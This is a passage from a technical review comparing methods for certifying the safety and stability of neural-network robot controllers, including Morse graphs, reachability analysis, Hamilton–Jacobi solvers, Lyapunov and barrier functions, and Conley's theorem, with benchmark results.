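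A bound is easier to prove if a person chooses the encoding. In a second example, Lutkus and colleagues describe two vehicles by their relative position and one vehicle's heading, which reduces six variables to three. The latent error is then no larger than the assumed limit on outside disturbances, so they can prove that the vehicles keep their distance.

Learned encoders for larger systems have not done as well. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Sets*, compressed 16 variables into eight for a simulated drone that carries a hanging load through a gate. Their training penalised the latent error directly, but the largest error over 547 test steps was still 2.46. After they allowed for this error, all three safety margins were negative, so they could not certify the drone.

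For the measure of vertical clearance, 99.5% of the errors were below 0.36, but the worst latent error could change it by up to about 2.7. Wu and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to extreme swings of the load near the edge of the training data. Their controller, which allows for uncertainty in the measured state, passed through the gate in all five test scenarios, while a version without this allowance passed in only one. These results are evidence of good performance, but they do not certify the controller.

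Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, come closest to a sound version of the method. They point out that *MORALS* has no guarantees on its latent dynamics. They replace the single predicted code with a set of possible next codes, because states that share a code can move differently. They learn this set with a Gaussian process that takes an extra hidden input, then widen it by an error bound before drawing arrows between cells. They restrict the encoder to convex functions, which lets them enclose the codes of goals and obstacles with high confidence. A cell passes only if every path from it reaches the goal and avoids the obstacles.

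The largest example is a simulated robot whose neural network policy uses distance readings in 24 directions. With the robot's position, this makes 26 variables, which the latent method compresses into two latent variables. It verified about 48% of the latent space by volume. In a six-variable example, the latent method verified the whole space, while after 51 minutes a direct grid had verified only states already in the goal.

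With fixed obstacles, the position of the robot with 26 variables determines all its distance readings, so its motion is two-dimensional, which is unlikely to be true of a humanoid. The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the unknown dynamics. Reed and colleagues need a bound on how rough the true map can be, which they can derive from a Lipschitz constant, and enough data for the network to learn the hidden input accurately. Their stated confidence of at least 99.99% covers the random sampling used to map regions into the latent space, but not the possibility that these assumptions are wrong.

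## Comparison with reachability analysis

A Morse graph describes where trajectories settle, however long that takes. Reachability analysis usually determines which states the robot can enter within a fixed period, such as the next few seconds, and whether any of them are unsafe. Its two main forms are set propagation, which follows a set of starting states forwards in time, and Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which works backwards from an unsafe set or a target to find the states that lead there.

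### Following a set forwards

Set propagation starts from a box of states. At each control step, the program bounds the torques that the policy network can produce anywhere in the current set, then encloses every motion those torques can cause until the next step. If no enclosure touches an unsafe region, no trajectory from the original box enters one.

The enclosures come in several shapes:

- An interval enclosure is a box, with one range for each variable.
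- A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. A linear map sends a zonotope exactly to another zonotope.
- A star set also combines a centre with fixed vectors, but the multipliers satisfy a list of linear inequalities. This helps it follow the kinks of a ReLU network.
- A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval for the remaining error, so it can describe curved sets.

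Every enclosure may be slightly too large, and the next step starts from the excess. Suppose the closed-loop map turns the plane by 45° and shrinks it to 80% of its size. A square that starts upright is tilted after one step, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. Interval enclosures therefore grow by a factor of 0.8 × √2, or about 1.13, at every step, while the true set shrinks:

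| Steps | True half-width | Half-width of interval enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.064 | 0.128 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.344 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 1.181 |

This growth is called the wrapping effect. Zonotopes avoid it here because the map is linear, but the dynamics of a robot with a neural network policy are nonlinear, so some over-approximation remains.

### What current tools can prove

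Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the latest results from an annual friendly competition for verifying neural network controllers. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks with 2 to 12 state variables and horizons from 0.4 to 40 seconds. Several benchmarks have more than one version, and each tool's entry covers a different selection:

| Tool | Main enclosures | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
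|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | Linear bounds, Taylor models | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | Zonotopes, Taylor models | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | Intervals, polytopes | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The table leaves out one immrax result, which the report lists as disproved in one place and verified in another. Immrax also analysed a slightly different problem, in which the network updates its output continuously instead of at fixed intervals. On the single pendulum, this difference led immrax to disprove a property that the other three tools proved.

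The largest system any tool verified is a quadrotor with 12 state variables, which has to reach a given altitude and hold it within a five-second horizon. CORA verified it in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting range a hundredth as wide.

The quadrotor's twelve variables are far too many for a Morse graph on a full grid, but this comparison overstates the advantage of set propagation. The quadrotor's positions and velocities start within 0.4 of zero, and its angles and rotation rates start at exactly zero. The proof therefore covers only a six-dimensional slice of the state space, whereas a Morse graph covers every initial state.

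Long sequences of control steps are harder to verify. The cart-and-pole controller updates every 0.02 seconds and must hold the pole almost still between the eighth and tenth seconds. CORA proved this only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume of starting states.

No tool solved the spacecraft docking benchmark, although it has only four variables and linear dynamics. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its nonlinear safety condition. They also write that CORA's reachable set "explodes over time" while the simulations look stable, which suggests that accumulated enclosure error also contributed.

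The way a policy is trained can make it much easier to verify. For a robot that drives around an obstacle, CORA needed 412 seconds to verify a policy trained with standard reinforcement learning and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states. The networks in the competition are still small, with at most about a thousand neurons, and the returning tools solved essentially the same instances as in 2025.

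### Working backwards from failure

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability describes the unsafe set with a function g that is zero or negative inside it and positive outside. The value V(τ, x) is the lowest g that the robot will reach within time τ from state x if its controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst. States with V ≤ 0 are those from which the disturbance can force a failure in time. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, write the equation for V as

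max{∂V/∂τ − H(x, ∇V), V − g} = 0, with V(0, x) = g(x)

H(x, p) = max over u of min over d of p · F(x, u, d)

where F gives the velocity of the state for control u and disturbance d. H is the best rate of change in V that the controller can secure against the worst disturbance. The second term, V − g, keeps V from rising above g, so a robot that is already in the unsafe set counts as failed even if it could leave.

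For example, suppose a boat is x metres from some rocks. Its motor can push it away at up to 0.5 metres per second, but the current can push it towards the rocks at up to 1 metre per second. With g(x) = x, the solution is V = x − 0.5τ. The current can therefore push the boat onto the rocks within ten seconds from any distance up to five metres.

One can analyse a fixed policy by replacing the best control with the policy's own output. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) do this for controllers with imperfect sensors in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. If the policy is a neural network, they bound its possible outputs over all permitted sensor errors and treat the worst output in that range as a disturbance.

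They also ran both forms of reachability analysis on one neural network policy, for a rover with three state variables that drives towards an obstacle. The table gives the volume of starting states that each method could not rule out as unsafe. The set-propagation tool was NNV 2.0:

| Horizon | Hamilton–Jacobi | Set propagation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 |
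| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 |

Lin and colleagues attribute the growing ratio to the wrapping effect. Their set-propagation run made the effect worse by replacing each set with a box after every step, so tools that keep more detailed shapes might do better.

Hamilton–Jacobi analysis also finds failures that random tests miss. For a related controller, Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with random sensor errors from every grid state and still missed many unsafe starting states, because random errors rarely occur in the most damaging order.

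The usual solver stores V on a grid, whose size grows with dimension as a Morse graph's does. The grid also introduces numerical error, and *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is hard to predict how fine the grid must be. Without a bound on this error, the computed safe set is a good estimate but not a certificate.

### Neural solvers

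A neural network can store V without a grid. Training reduces the residual, the amount by which the network fails to satisfy the equation, at sampled states and times. Solanki and colleagues turn a bound on the residual into a bound on V. If the network is off by at most ε₁ at the end time T and its residual is at most ε₂ everywhere, its error at time t is at most

ε₁ + ε₂(T − t)

The bound grows only linearly with the horizon, unlike the interval enclosures above. A solver proves the residual bound by searching the whole domain for a violation. The paper's worked example has two state variables, a one-second horizon and a network with 16 neurons. The smallest error the solver could prove was 0.243, which took 92 minutes. This is large, since by the paper's formula the function that defines the initial set is only −0.5 at its lowest.

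Givens and colleagues handle up to 13 variables, but without a formal proof. Ordinary training penalises errors in both directions equally, so the network can rate an unsafe state as safe. *ConDR* instead trains the residual to stay below −ε, which makes V more conservative. If that condition holds everywhere, the result remains valid under any model error that changes H by at most ε. When the gradient of V has norm at most 1, this includes every velocity error up to ε, so ε is much like the margin of an attracting block.

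In tests with two aircraft, Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster and the evader slower than the model assumed. Collision rates stayed level until the relative change in speed was about as large as ε, then rose. For a quadrotor with 13 variables, using the learned V to override an unsafe controller reduced collisions from 8.5% to 5.2%, while an earlier neural solver, DeepReach, reduced them only to 8.1%.

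The guarantee for the trained network is statistical. It uses 200,000 samples to bound the residual on 99% of states and times, with 99.9% confidence. The theorem needs a bound on all states and times, and for the quadrotor, about 3% of the samples violated the required inequality.

Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* that turning a probabilistic reachability bound into a deterministic one requires extra assumptions about the dynamics and a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension. The same difficulty applies to certificates from fitted Morse graphs.

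### Safe sets without a time limit

Some neural Hamilton–Jacobi methods remove the horizon. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, fix the policy and train a network V that must satisfy two conditions at every state. In this work V ≤ 0 marks the safe side:

- If V(x) ≤ 0, then x is safe.
- If V(x) ≤ 0, then V(f(x)) ≤ 0.

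A robot that starts in the set where V ≤ 0 never leaves it. The set resembles an attracting block, except that trajectories may move along its boundary, so its margin can be zero.

A mixed-integer program checks both conditions. It treats every ReLU as a switch that is either on or off and searches the combinations for a state that breaks a condition. If the search finds none, the conditions hold. The main results are below, with the certified share estimated from simulations of 100 steps:

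| System | Variables | Share of safe starts certified | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 97% | 2 minutes |
| Unicycle | 3 | 95% | 21 minutes |
| Model racing car | 4 | 62% | 29 minutes |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 45% | 33 minutes |
| Robot arm | 6 | 70% | 29 minutes |

The program can only handle piecewise affine functions, so Clement and colleagues replace nonlinear dynamics with a fitted ReLU network, and the proof applies to that network. They suggest adding a margin to the second condition but did not compute one. If the fitted model always gives V ≤ −m at the next state and V has Lipschitz constant L, the set remains invariant for any true map within m/L of the model.

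Clement and colleagues certified a simple backup controller for a racing car, but it collided in four of five simulated runs that included sensing errors and a steering delay. The controller they wanted to protect collided in all five. The full safety system switched between the two controllers and braked when the car left the certified region or its operating limits, and it had no collisions in these runs. The proof alone does not explain this result because it does not cover the braking rule.

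The fixed policies in this line of work are also mostly linear. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024), which introduced the verification procedure, includes nine tasks, and only the robot dog task uses a neural network policy. In that task, a single fitted network replaces both the policy and the robot's body.

### One step from every cell

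Building an outer approximation, the graph from which a Morse graph is derived, also requires a reachability computation, but only for one step from each cell. A graph search then replaces further propagation and can cover paths of any length because the number of cells is finite.

The rotating map shrinks the distance from the centre to 80% at each step. On a grid over a disc of radius 1, rounding up to whole cells adds at most one cell diagonal of enclosure error per step, so all recurrent cells lie within five diagonals of the centre, or 0.071 for cells 0.01 wide. Interval propagation from a small square fails on the same map because it puts one box around the whole tilted set, which the grid can represent as a union of many small boxes.

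The region of attraction that Rivas and colleagues read off the graph comes with no limit on how many steps a trajectory takes to arrive, but the longest paths in the same graph give one. For arctan(4x) with cells of width 0.25, the longest path from [0.25, 0.5] to the right-hand attractor's cell has three steps, so every trajectory starting in [0.25, 0.5] reaches the attractor's cell within three steps.

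Set propagation can sometimes extend its guarantee to all future time without a grid. If an enclosure lies strictly inside the set it started from, trajectories from that set keep returning to it forever. With zonotopes, the square under the rotating map meets this condition after two steps, when its half-width has fallen from 0.1 to 0.064. This check is promising for robots with a dozen variables, but someone has to propose a suitable set first, whereas computing a Morse graph finds such sets automatically.

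Formal verification has long used such graphs, known as finite abstractions. A model checker is a program that tests whether every path in a graph satisfies a required behaviour, such as "avoid these cells until you reach those". If every path does, so does every trajectory. The converse can fail because the graph may contain spurious paths, which no trajectory follows. For the same reason, finding a path does not prove that a particular kind of motion exists. That requires further evidence, such as a non-trivial Conley index.

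Reachability tools could also supply the sound image bounds that studies of learned controllers lack. On the competition's single pendulum, CROWN-Reach took 0.65 seconds and CORA 4.1 seconds to enclose one second of motion from a box of initial states. At those speeds, the 65,536 cells in Vieira and colleagues' pendulum study would take between 12 hours and about three days on one machine. Their cells are smaller than the competition's box, which should help, but their policy and motor are different. The enclosures would also cover the motion between steps, so the graph could rule out brief collisions between the pole and a person standing nearby.

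### The methods side by side

The dimensions below are the largest in the work discussed so far, with Morse graphs computed directly on the full state space:

| Method | What it establishes | Horizon | Disturbances | Variables | Sound for a neural policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morse graph | Where every start ends up | Unlimited | Any error up to ρ at each step | 4 | Yes, with sound image bounds, which controller studies lacked |
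| Set propagation | Whether one set of starts reaches a goal or avoids danger | 0.4–40 s | Bounded inputs, tiny in the benchmarks | 12 | Yes, for known equations |
| Hamilton–Jacobi on a grid | Which starts can be forced into failure | Up to 20 s | Worst case within bounds | 3 | Only with a bound on grid error |
| *ConDR* | The same, for the best available controller | 1 s | Worst case, plus model error up to ε | 13 | No, the bound is statistical |
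| Verified neural V | A safe set the robot never leaves | Unlimited | None in the proof | 6 | For the fitted model only |

All the methods except the Morse graph need a goal or an unsafe set specified in advance. This helps when checking for collisions, because the computation can concentrate on the obstacle, but it is less useful for finding failures that nobody expected. A reachability test can show that the pendulum fails to reach upright within ten seconds, but it does not by itself reveal that the pole has a stable resting place below the horizontal. A Morse graph includes that resting place even if nobody was looking for it.

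Model error can also accumulate in set propagation, which adds an allowance for it at every step until the horizon ends, whereas an attracting block only has to absorb the error of one step. But the block guarantees only that the robot stays inside it, while a reachable set can give much more detail about where the robot is at a particular moment.

No published study appears to have applied both Morse graphs and either form of reachability analysis to the same learned policy. Vieira and colleagues compared their graphs only with Lyapunov methods, while Lin and colleagues compared the two forms of reachability with each other. The competition's single pendulum would be an easy first test case because it has two state variables and its network and equations are public.

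## Comparison with Lyapunov functions

Reachability analysis follows the robot's possible states forwards or backwards in time. A Lyapunov function makes this unnecessary if the question is whether the robot reaches one known target. It gives each state x a number V(x) that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and lower after every step:

V(f(x)) < V(x) for every x other than the target

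The inequality concerns a single step, but it can settle the robot's behaviour for all future time.

### From a falling number to a region of attraction

The inequality usually holds only on some region X around the target, so V could fall at every step inside X and the robot could still leave X. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) rules this out with level sets, the sets of states where V is below a given value.

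Let c* be the lowest value of V among the states outside X that the robot could reach from X in one step. For any c below c*, the states in X with V < c form a region of attraction. If the robot starts in this set, V is still below c after one step. The robot must still be in X, because V would be at least c* if it had left. The same argument applies to each later step, so the robot stays in the set. V keeps falling, and it can only level off at the target.

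Because the level set has to fit inside X, it may leave out much of X. For a pendulum, Ledesma Martin and Pauli proved that V falls throughout a box with an area of 576 (in radians times radians per second), but the level sets from their best type of network covered an average of 132.

### How much model error a level set tolerates

If the robot follows the differential equation ẋ = F(x), V changes at the rate ∇V(x)·F(x). Suppose that V falls at a rate of at least c everywhere on the boundary of a level set, and that V has Lipschitz constant K, so its gradient ∇V is never longer than K. If the true velocity differs from F(x) by e, the rate of change of V differs by ∇V(x)·e, which is at most K‖e‖. As long as ‖e‖ is below c/K, V still falls everywhere on the boundary, and no trajectory can leave the set.

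For a closed-loop map, the condition must hold at every state in the set, not just on the boundary, because one step can carry the robot from deep inside the set to the outside. If the set is {V ≤ ℓ} and V is at most ℓ − c after one step from any state in it, then a map error smaller than c/K cannot raise V above ℓ, where K is a Lipschitz constant of V.

Such a set is an attracting block, and its margin is at least c/K. The margin can be larger because it depends only on the set, while c/K also depends on V, the function used to describe the set. For arctan(4x), the interval from 1 to 1.786 is centred on the attractor at 1.393 and has a margin of 0.326. If V is the distance to the attractor, c/K is also 0.326. If V is the square of that distance, the level set is the same interval, but c/K is only 0.19. An engineer who has a Lyapunov function can therefore sometimes certify a larger model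 error by measuring the margin of the level set directly.

Under a model error, the robot stays in the set but may no longer converge to the exact target. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) allow for this in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* by requiring V to decrease under every disturbance up to a stated size, except within a small ball around the target. The robot then ends up near the target and stays there. Their networks have a Lipschitz bound set in advance, so K is known.

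A similar approach can handle parameter errors. In the doctoral thesis *Constructive Learning for Agile Underactuated Control*, Jimenez Rodriguez (2026) certifies a level set for a two-wheeled segway that stays invariant when every physical parameter is off by up to 2%. The check samples the set's boundary and extends the result to the points between samples.

### Conley's theorem

An ordinary Lyapunov function V cannot be valid across a whole state space that contains a second attractor. For example, at a state x where the pendulum is stuck, f(x) = x, so V cannot decrease there.

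Conley's complete Lyapunov function is continuous, stays constant on each connected piece of the recurrent set, and decreases along every other trajectory. He proved that every continuous system on a compact state space has one.

The theorem uses a broad notion of recurrence, which *On Conley's Fundamental Theorem of Dynamical Systems* defines with chains. A state is chain recurrent if, for every ε > 0, one can return to it by following the system and making jumps smaller than ε. Paths in a Morse graph computation are similar because the error allowance ρ also permits a small jump at every step.

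*The random case of Conley's theorem* (2007) describes the proof in two steps. The first describes the recurrent set in terms of attractors. Each attractor has a matching repeller, the set of states that do not converge to it. A state is not recurrent exactly when it lies between some attractor and its repeller. The second step gives each attractor a function that is 0 on the attractor, 1 on its repeller and between 0 and 1 elsewhere. Adding these functions, with shrinking weights in case there are infinitely many, gives a complete Lyapunov function.

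For arctan(4x) on [−3, 3], two such functions are enough. The attractor at 1.393 has the repeller [−3, 0], and the attractor at −1.393 has the repeller [0, 3]. Both functions equal 1 at 0, so their sum there is 2. At each attractor, one function is 0 and the other is 1, so the sum is 1. The sum therefore falls from 2 to 1 along a trajectory from the unstable fixed point at 0 to either attractor.

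A Morse decomposition and a complete Lyapunov function V thus describe the same structure. Given a finite Morse decomposition, one can choose V to equal k on the k-th Morse set. *On the evolution of slow dispersal in multi-species communities* (2020) uses this form of the theorem. Conversely, if V does not take the value a on any recurrent set, then V strictly decreases from every state with V = a, so {V ≤ a} is an attracting block. A Morse graph lists these blocks, and V also assigns a value to every state.

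*Conley's fundamental theorem for a class of hybrid systems* (2020) extends the theorem to a class of systems with sudden resets, such as robots with impacts.

### Computing a complete Lyapunov function

A Morse graph computation already contains a rough Lyapunov function. Treating each recurrent component as a single node lets us define a cell's height as the length of the longest path from it to the bottom of the graph. For arctan(4x) with cells of width 1, the two attractor cells have height 0, and the middle pair and the two outermost cells have height 1. Every arrow between different components leads to a lower height, so the height falls along every trajectory except within a recurrent component. Kalies and colleagues cite several papers on computing Lyapunov functions from grids, starting with one by Ban and Kalies in 2006.

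Another family of methods produces a smooth function V for a differential equation. *Existence of complete Lyapunov functions with prescribed orbital derivative* (2021) proves that one can choose in advance how fast V falls on any compact set without recurrent states. A program can therefore require V to fall at rate 1 at thousands of chosen points and solve for a smooth function that comes closest to meeting this requirement.

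A poor fit suggests an attractor, saddle or other recurrent set. For example, if a pole rocks back and forth with a period of two seconds, V would have to drop by 2 during each cycle and yet return to its starting value, which is impossible. The sets found this way are only estimates, because the program does not check V between the chosen points.

Both approaches must cover the whole state space with cells or points, so they have the same dimension limits as a Morse graph.

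### Training a policy together with its certificate

Most recent work on learned controllers looks for an ordinary Lyapunov function V around one target instead of describing the global dynamics. V is a second neural network, trained together with the policy. The training loss penalises sampled states where V does not decrease.

Random samples rarely include the worst states, so the program also searches for counterexamples. It starts from random states and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that most worsens the violation. The program adds any state where V rises to the training data and continues training. Once the search finds no more counterexamples, a verifier tries to prove the inequality for every state in the region.

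Early work mostly used dReal, a program that determines whether any real numbers satisfy a formula. If it finds no state where V fails to fall, the inequality is proved. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use a mixed-integer program instead, as do Clement and colleagues. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains a third option, α,β-CROWN. This program computes linear upper and lower bounds on the change in V over a box of states. If the bounds are inconclusive, it splits the box and tries again, processing tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

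The verifier can also return "unknown" if it reaches its time limit, as *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) points out. Including the verifier's own bounds in the training loss can reduce this risk. For a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, the tutorial reports that this made the result five times faster to verify than training on counterexamples alone.

All these verifiers have trouble near the target, where V barely changes, so most studies exclude a small neighbourhood around it. Ledesma Martin and Pauli acknowledge that their proof therefore does not show that the robot converges to the target itself. The exclusion can also hide a mistake. *LLM2Cert* (2026), in which language models write certificates for a solver or proof checker to test, re-examines a path-following controller from 2022. The original proof excluded everything within 0.1 of the target, which turned out not to be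 an equilibrium under that controller. If V falls everywhere outside the excluded neighbourhood, the robot still ends up close to the target, as it would with an attracting block.

One can close the gap by analysing the linearised system near the target. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) does this for an iron ball held up by a magnet, a system with three state variables. The eigenvalues of the linearised system confirmed stability close to the target, and dReal verified the Lyapunov conditions on the rest of the region.

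### Results since 2025

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong et al., 2025) uses a theorem of Zubov to choose better training data. Let D(x) be the distance to the target, raised to some power and added up over the whole trajectory from x. D is finite if the robot converges quickly enough and infinite if it never converges. The function W = tanh(aD), for a constant a > 0, is therefore below 1 inside the basin and equal to 1 outside it.

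The first training stage fits a network to W. It samples states from both sides of the current estimate of the basin and enlarges the training box whenever successful trajectories leave it. The second stage removes counterexamples. The verifier then checks that V decreases along trajectories while its value is between c₁ and c₂. If it does, and no trajectory leaves through the side of the box, every trajectory that starts with V below c₂ eventually brings V below c₁ and keeps it there.

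For systems with two state variables, α,β-CROWN needed three to four seconds, while dReal took between two minutes and eleven hours. These are the main proofs from 2025 and 2026:

| Source | System | Variables | What it proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Pendulum, small torque limit | 2 | Region of attraction, average area 1,169 | 4 seconds |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Cart and pole | 4 | Region of attraction, average volume 306 | 21 hours |
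| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | One level set is invariant | 58 hours |
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Pendulum | 2 | Region of attraction, average area 821 | 4 minutes, with training |
| Wei and colleagues | Cart and pole | 4 | V falls despite disturbances | 14 seconds |
| Wei and colleagues | Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | V falls despite disturbances | 8 minutes |
| Wei and colleagues | Robot arm | 8 | V falls despite disturbances | 9.5 hours |

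The regions of attraction in the table exclude the small neighbourhoods of the target. The times are not directly comparable because the studies use different motor limits, regions and computers. Within the study by Wei and colleagues, however, dReal did not finish the same check for the six-variable quadrotor in six hours, and α,β-CROWN returned invalid numbers.

The largest improvements that Li and colleagues report are not certified. Their region for a six-variable quadrotor has about 150,000 times the volume of the best earlier one, though this makes it only about seven times as wide in each direction. The evidence for this region is a search that found no counterexamples. For a 12-variable quadrotor, the evidence is more than a million successful simulated trajectories.

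Passing a test on sampled trajectories can be much weaker evidence than formal verification. In the paper's cart and pole experiments, every system passed the sampled test after the first training stage alone, but none passed formal verification. Some of those policies may still have been good, since verification also fails if only the Lyapunov function V is wrong.

A neural network is not always the best choice for V. On a path-following vehicle, Ledesma Martin and Pauli certified an average area of 56 with a simple quadratic function and 24 with their best network.

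Their pendulum also shows how certified areas can mislead. Its product of mass, gravity and length is the same as that of Vieira and colleagues' pendulum, about 0.736, but its motor is roughly nine times as strong. The policy treats angles that differ by a full turn as different states. The largest certified region has an area of 1,511, and by design, no point on its edge can be more than twice as far from the target as any other, so the region must contain every state within about 10.9 of the target. One of these states is a motionless pole at 360°, which is already upright. The certificate guarantees that the policy will rotate this pole back a full turn, which is the unwinding that Bhat and Bernstein describe.

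### Barrier functions and contraction

A barrier function certifies safety without requiring convergence. It is a function h that is positive inside a safe set and zero on its boundary. Li and colleagues' tutorial gives the condition as

∇h(x)·F(x) ≥ −αh(x) for every x in the safe set

for some α > 0. The robot may approach the boundary, but h cannot fall once it reaches 0, so the robot cannot cross. The condition allows h to stay at exactly 0, which leaves no tolerance for model error. If h must rise at a rate of at least c on the boundary, the earlier argument again gives a tolerance of c/K.

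In a contracting region, any two nearby trajectories approach each other exponentially under a suitable measure of distance. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) trained a policy and such a measure together for a quadrotor with ten variables. Training took 644 seconds and proved contraction over a region 20 metres wide in each direction.

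This result covers more variables than any Lyapunov proof in the table, but it does not establish a region of attraction. The proof does not show that trajectories stay in the region, and in simulation some left it and returned. The policy's outputs are also unbounded. If a suitable region is both contracting and invariant, all trajectories in it converge to a single equilibrium, and its Morse decomposition has only one set. Contraction therefore cannot describe a region that contains both a success and a failure.

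### One target or the whole picture

For the pendulum with the linear controller, a Lyapunov function for the upright position contains no information about the stuck positions on either side. An engineer would only notice that the certified region stops growing, which could also happen because V is a poor fit. The engineer could certify each stuck position with its own Lyapunov function, but would first have to find the position, for example with a Morse graph.

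Unlike Conley-Morse analysis, Lyapunov training changes the policy until a proof succeeds. This is useful for someone building a new controller but not for someone assessing an existing one. In principle, one can freeze the policy and train only V, but existing policies may be much harder to verify, since even training on counterexamples can produce networks that are hard for verifiers to handle. Wei and colleagues start by training the policy to imitate a linear controller, as do Ledesma Martin and Pauli, whose policies have only 177 parameters.

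The Lyapunov methods offer stronger soundness guarantees. Their proofs cover every state in the verified region and use the policy's actual weights, whereas the published Morse graphs of learned controllers depend on estimated Lipschitz constants. But the proofs need equations for the robot, which may be approximations. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network fitted to them, so a proof there applies to the fitted network. Of the Lyapunov studies in the table, only the one by Wei and colleagues allows for disturbances.

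α,β-CROWN, like the reachability tools, could supply the sound image bounds that those Morse graphs lack if the policy's weights and the robot's equations are known.

Lyapunov methods also handle more variables, up to eight compared with four for Morse graphs on the full state space. They split boxes only where the bounds are inconclusive and need to resolve only one region. Their computing time still grows quickly. In Wei and colleagues' tests, a robot with eight variables took nearly 70 times as long as one with six, although the two robots also differ in other ways.

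The six-variable quadrotor example suggests a way to combine the approaches. Li and colleagues could not prove that V falls throughout the region, but they did prove that no trajectory leaves one sublevel set of V, because V falls strictly everywhere on its boundary. They therefore found the kind of trapping region that Conley's theory builds on without using a six-dimensional grid. Their proof does not establish how many attractors the set contains.

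### What the 2022 comparison leaves open

In the 2022 experiments, the Morse graph found far more of the learned pendulum policy's region of attraction than a Lyapunov neural network did. This result is weak evidence about the methods above, because no solver checked the network's results. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) describes the network's certificates as statistical.

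Methods that pair a network with a verifier already existed. Vieira and colleagues list several under related work but do not test them. The later advances, such as faster verifiers and better training data, came from methods of this kind.

The newer results do not reverse the 2022 ranking either. Li and colleagues train their own policies, so a larger certified region may reflect a better policy as well as a better certificate. Vieira and colleagues kept each policy fixed and measured how much of its region of attraction each method could find. A fair test would freeze one policy with known weights, train only V, and compare the certified level set with a Morse graph computed from sound image bounds. The learned pendulum policy from 2022 would be a good choice because it has failure modes that only the Morse graph would list.

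## What these certificates leave out

Computing a Morse graph for the learned pendulum policy with sound image bounds would turn its regions of attraction into certificates. These would show which initial states lead to an upright pole, but not whether the pole hits anything on the way or how long it takes. An engineer can get some of this missing information from the same graph, but the rest requires a larger state space or assumptions that the theorems do not make.

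### Collisions on the way to the goal

A weak motor has to swing the pole back and forth before lifting it, so the pole sweeps through a wide arc. It can hit a person standing in that arc even if the pole's starting state is in the region of attraction.

An engineer can rule out paths that reach the goal through an obstacle by replacing the outgoing arrows of every cell that overlaps an obstacle with a single arrow to a failure node that has no exit. A cell then counts only if every path from it ends at the goal, which means that none of those paths passes through an unsafe cell. This test has no time limit, whereas reachability tools usually prove safety for a fixed number of seconds.

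The arrows must account for the motion during each step as well as where it ends. Suppose a robot moves continuously along a line, going from x to arctan(4x) each second, and a wall fills the cell [2, 2.5]. With cells of width 0.5, the image of [2.5, 3] is [1.471, 1.488], so that cell's only arrow goes to [1, 1.5] and the test certifies the cell. But the robot cannot get from 2.5 to 1.5 without going through the wall. The program therefore has to enclose the whole motion over the step and add an arrow to the failure node if the enclosure touches an obstacle.

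### Time and cost

Vieira and colleagues' two acrobot controllers both reached the goal from every simulated start, but one took about half as long as the other. Both have the same region of attraction, which does not reflect the difference in time.

The longest path in the graph can bound the arrival time from a certified cell, but no single bound covers a whole basin if the basin has a boundary inside the state space, because trajectories that start close to the boundary can take arbitrarily long to move away from it. Under arctan(4x), a trajectory starting at 10⁻⁶ takes 11 steps to reach the attractor's cell [1, 2], and one starting at 10⁻¹² takes 21. Spurious recurrence can also remove the bound, since paths that repeat a cycle can be arbitrarily long.

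A similar method bounds cumulative quantities such as energy use. If each arrow is labeled with the most energy the motor could use during that step, the highest total along any path to the goal bounds the energy needed to reach it. After arrival, the highest average over any loop inside the node bounds the long-run average consumption. These bounds may be pessimistic, because the worst steps along a path need not all occur in one trajectory.

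### Standing still and circling in one node

Aladin and colleagues explain that the attractors in their graphs can be stable states or repeating cycles. A humanoid that stands still and one that keeps stepping in a small circle could therefore end in the same node.

The Conley index does not always distinguish a pole that stands still from one that keeps wobbling. For continuous-time systems, *Conley Index Theory for a Class of Hybrid Systems* cites a theorem that an invariant set contains an equilibrium if its index has exactly one feature, but trajectories need not converge to that equilibrium. Suppose the upright position is unstable and a small attracting wobble surrounds it. The wobble contributes 1 + t and the equilibrium contributes t². In a disc-shaped block around both, the t and t² cancel, leaving an index of 1, the same as for a pole that stands still.

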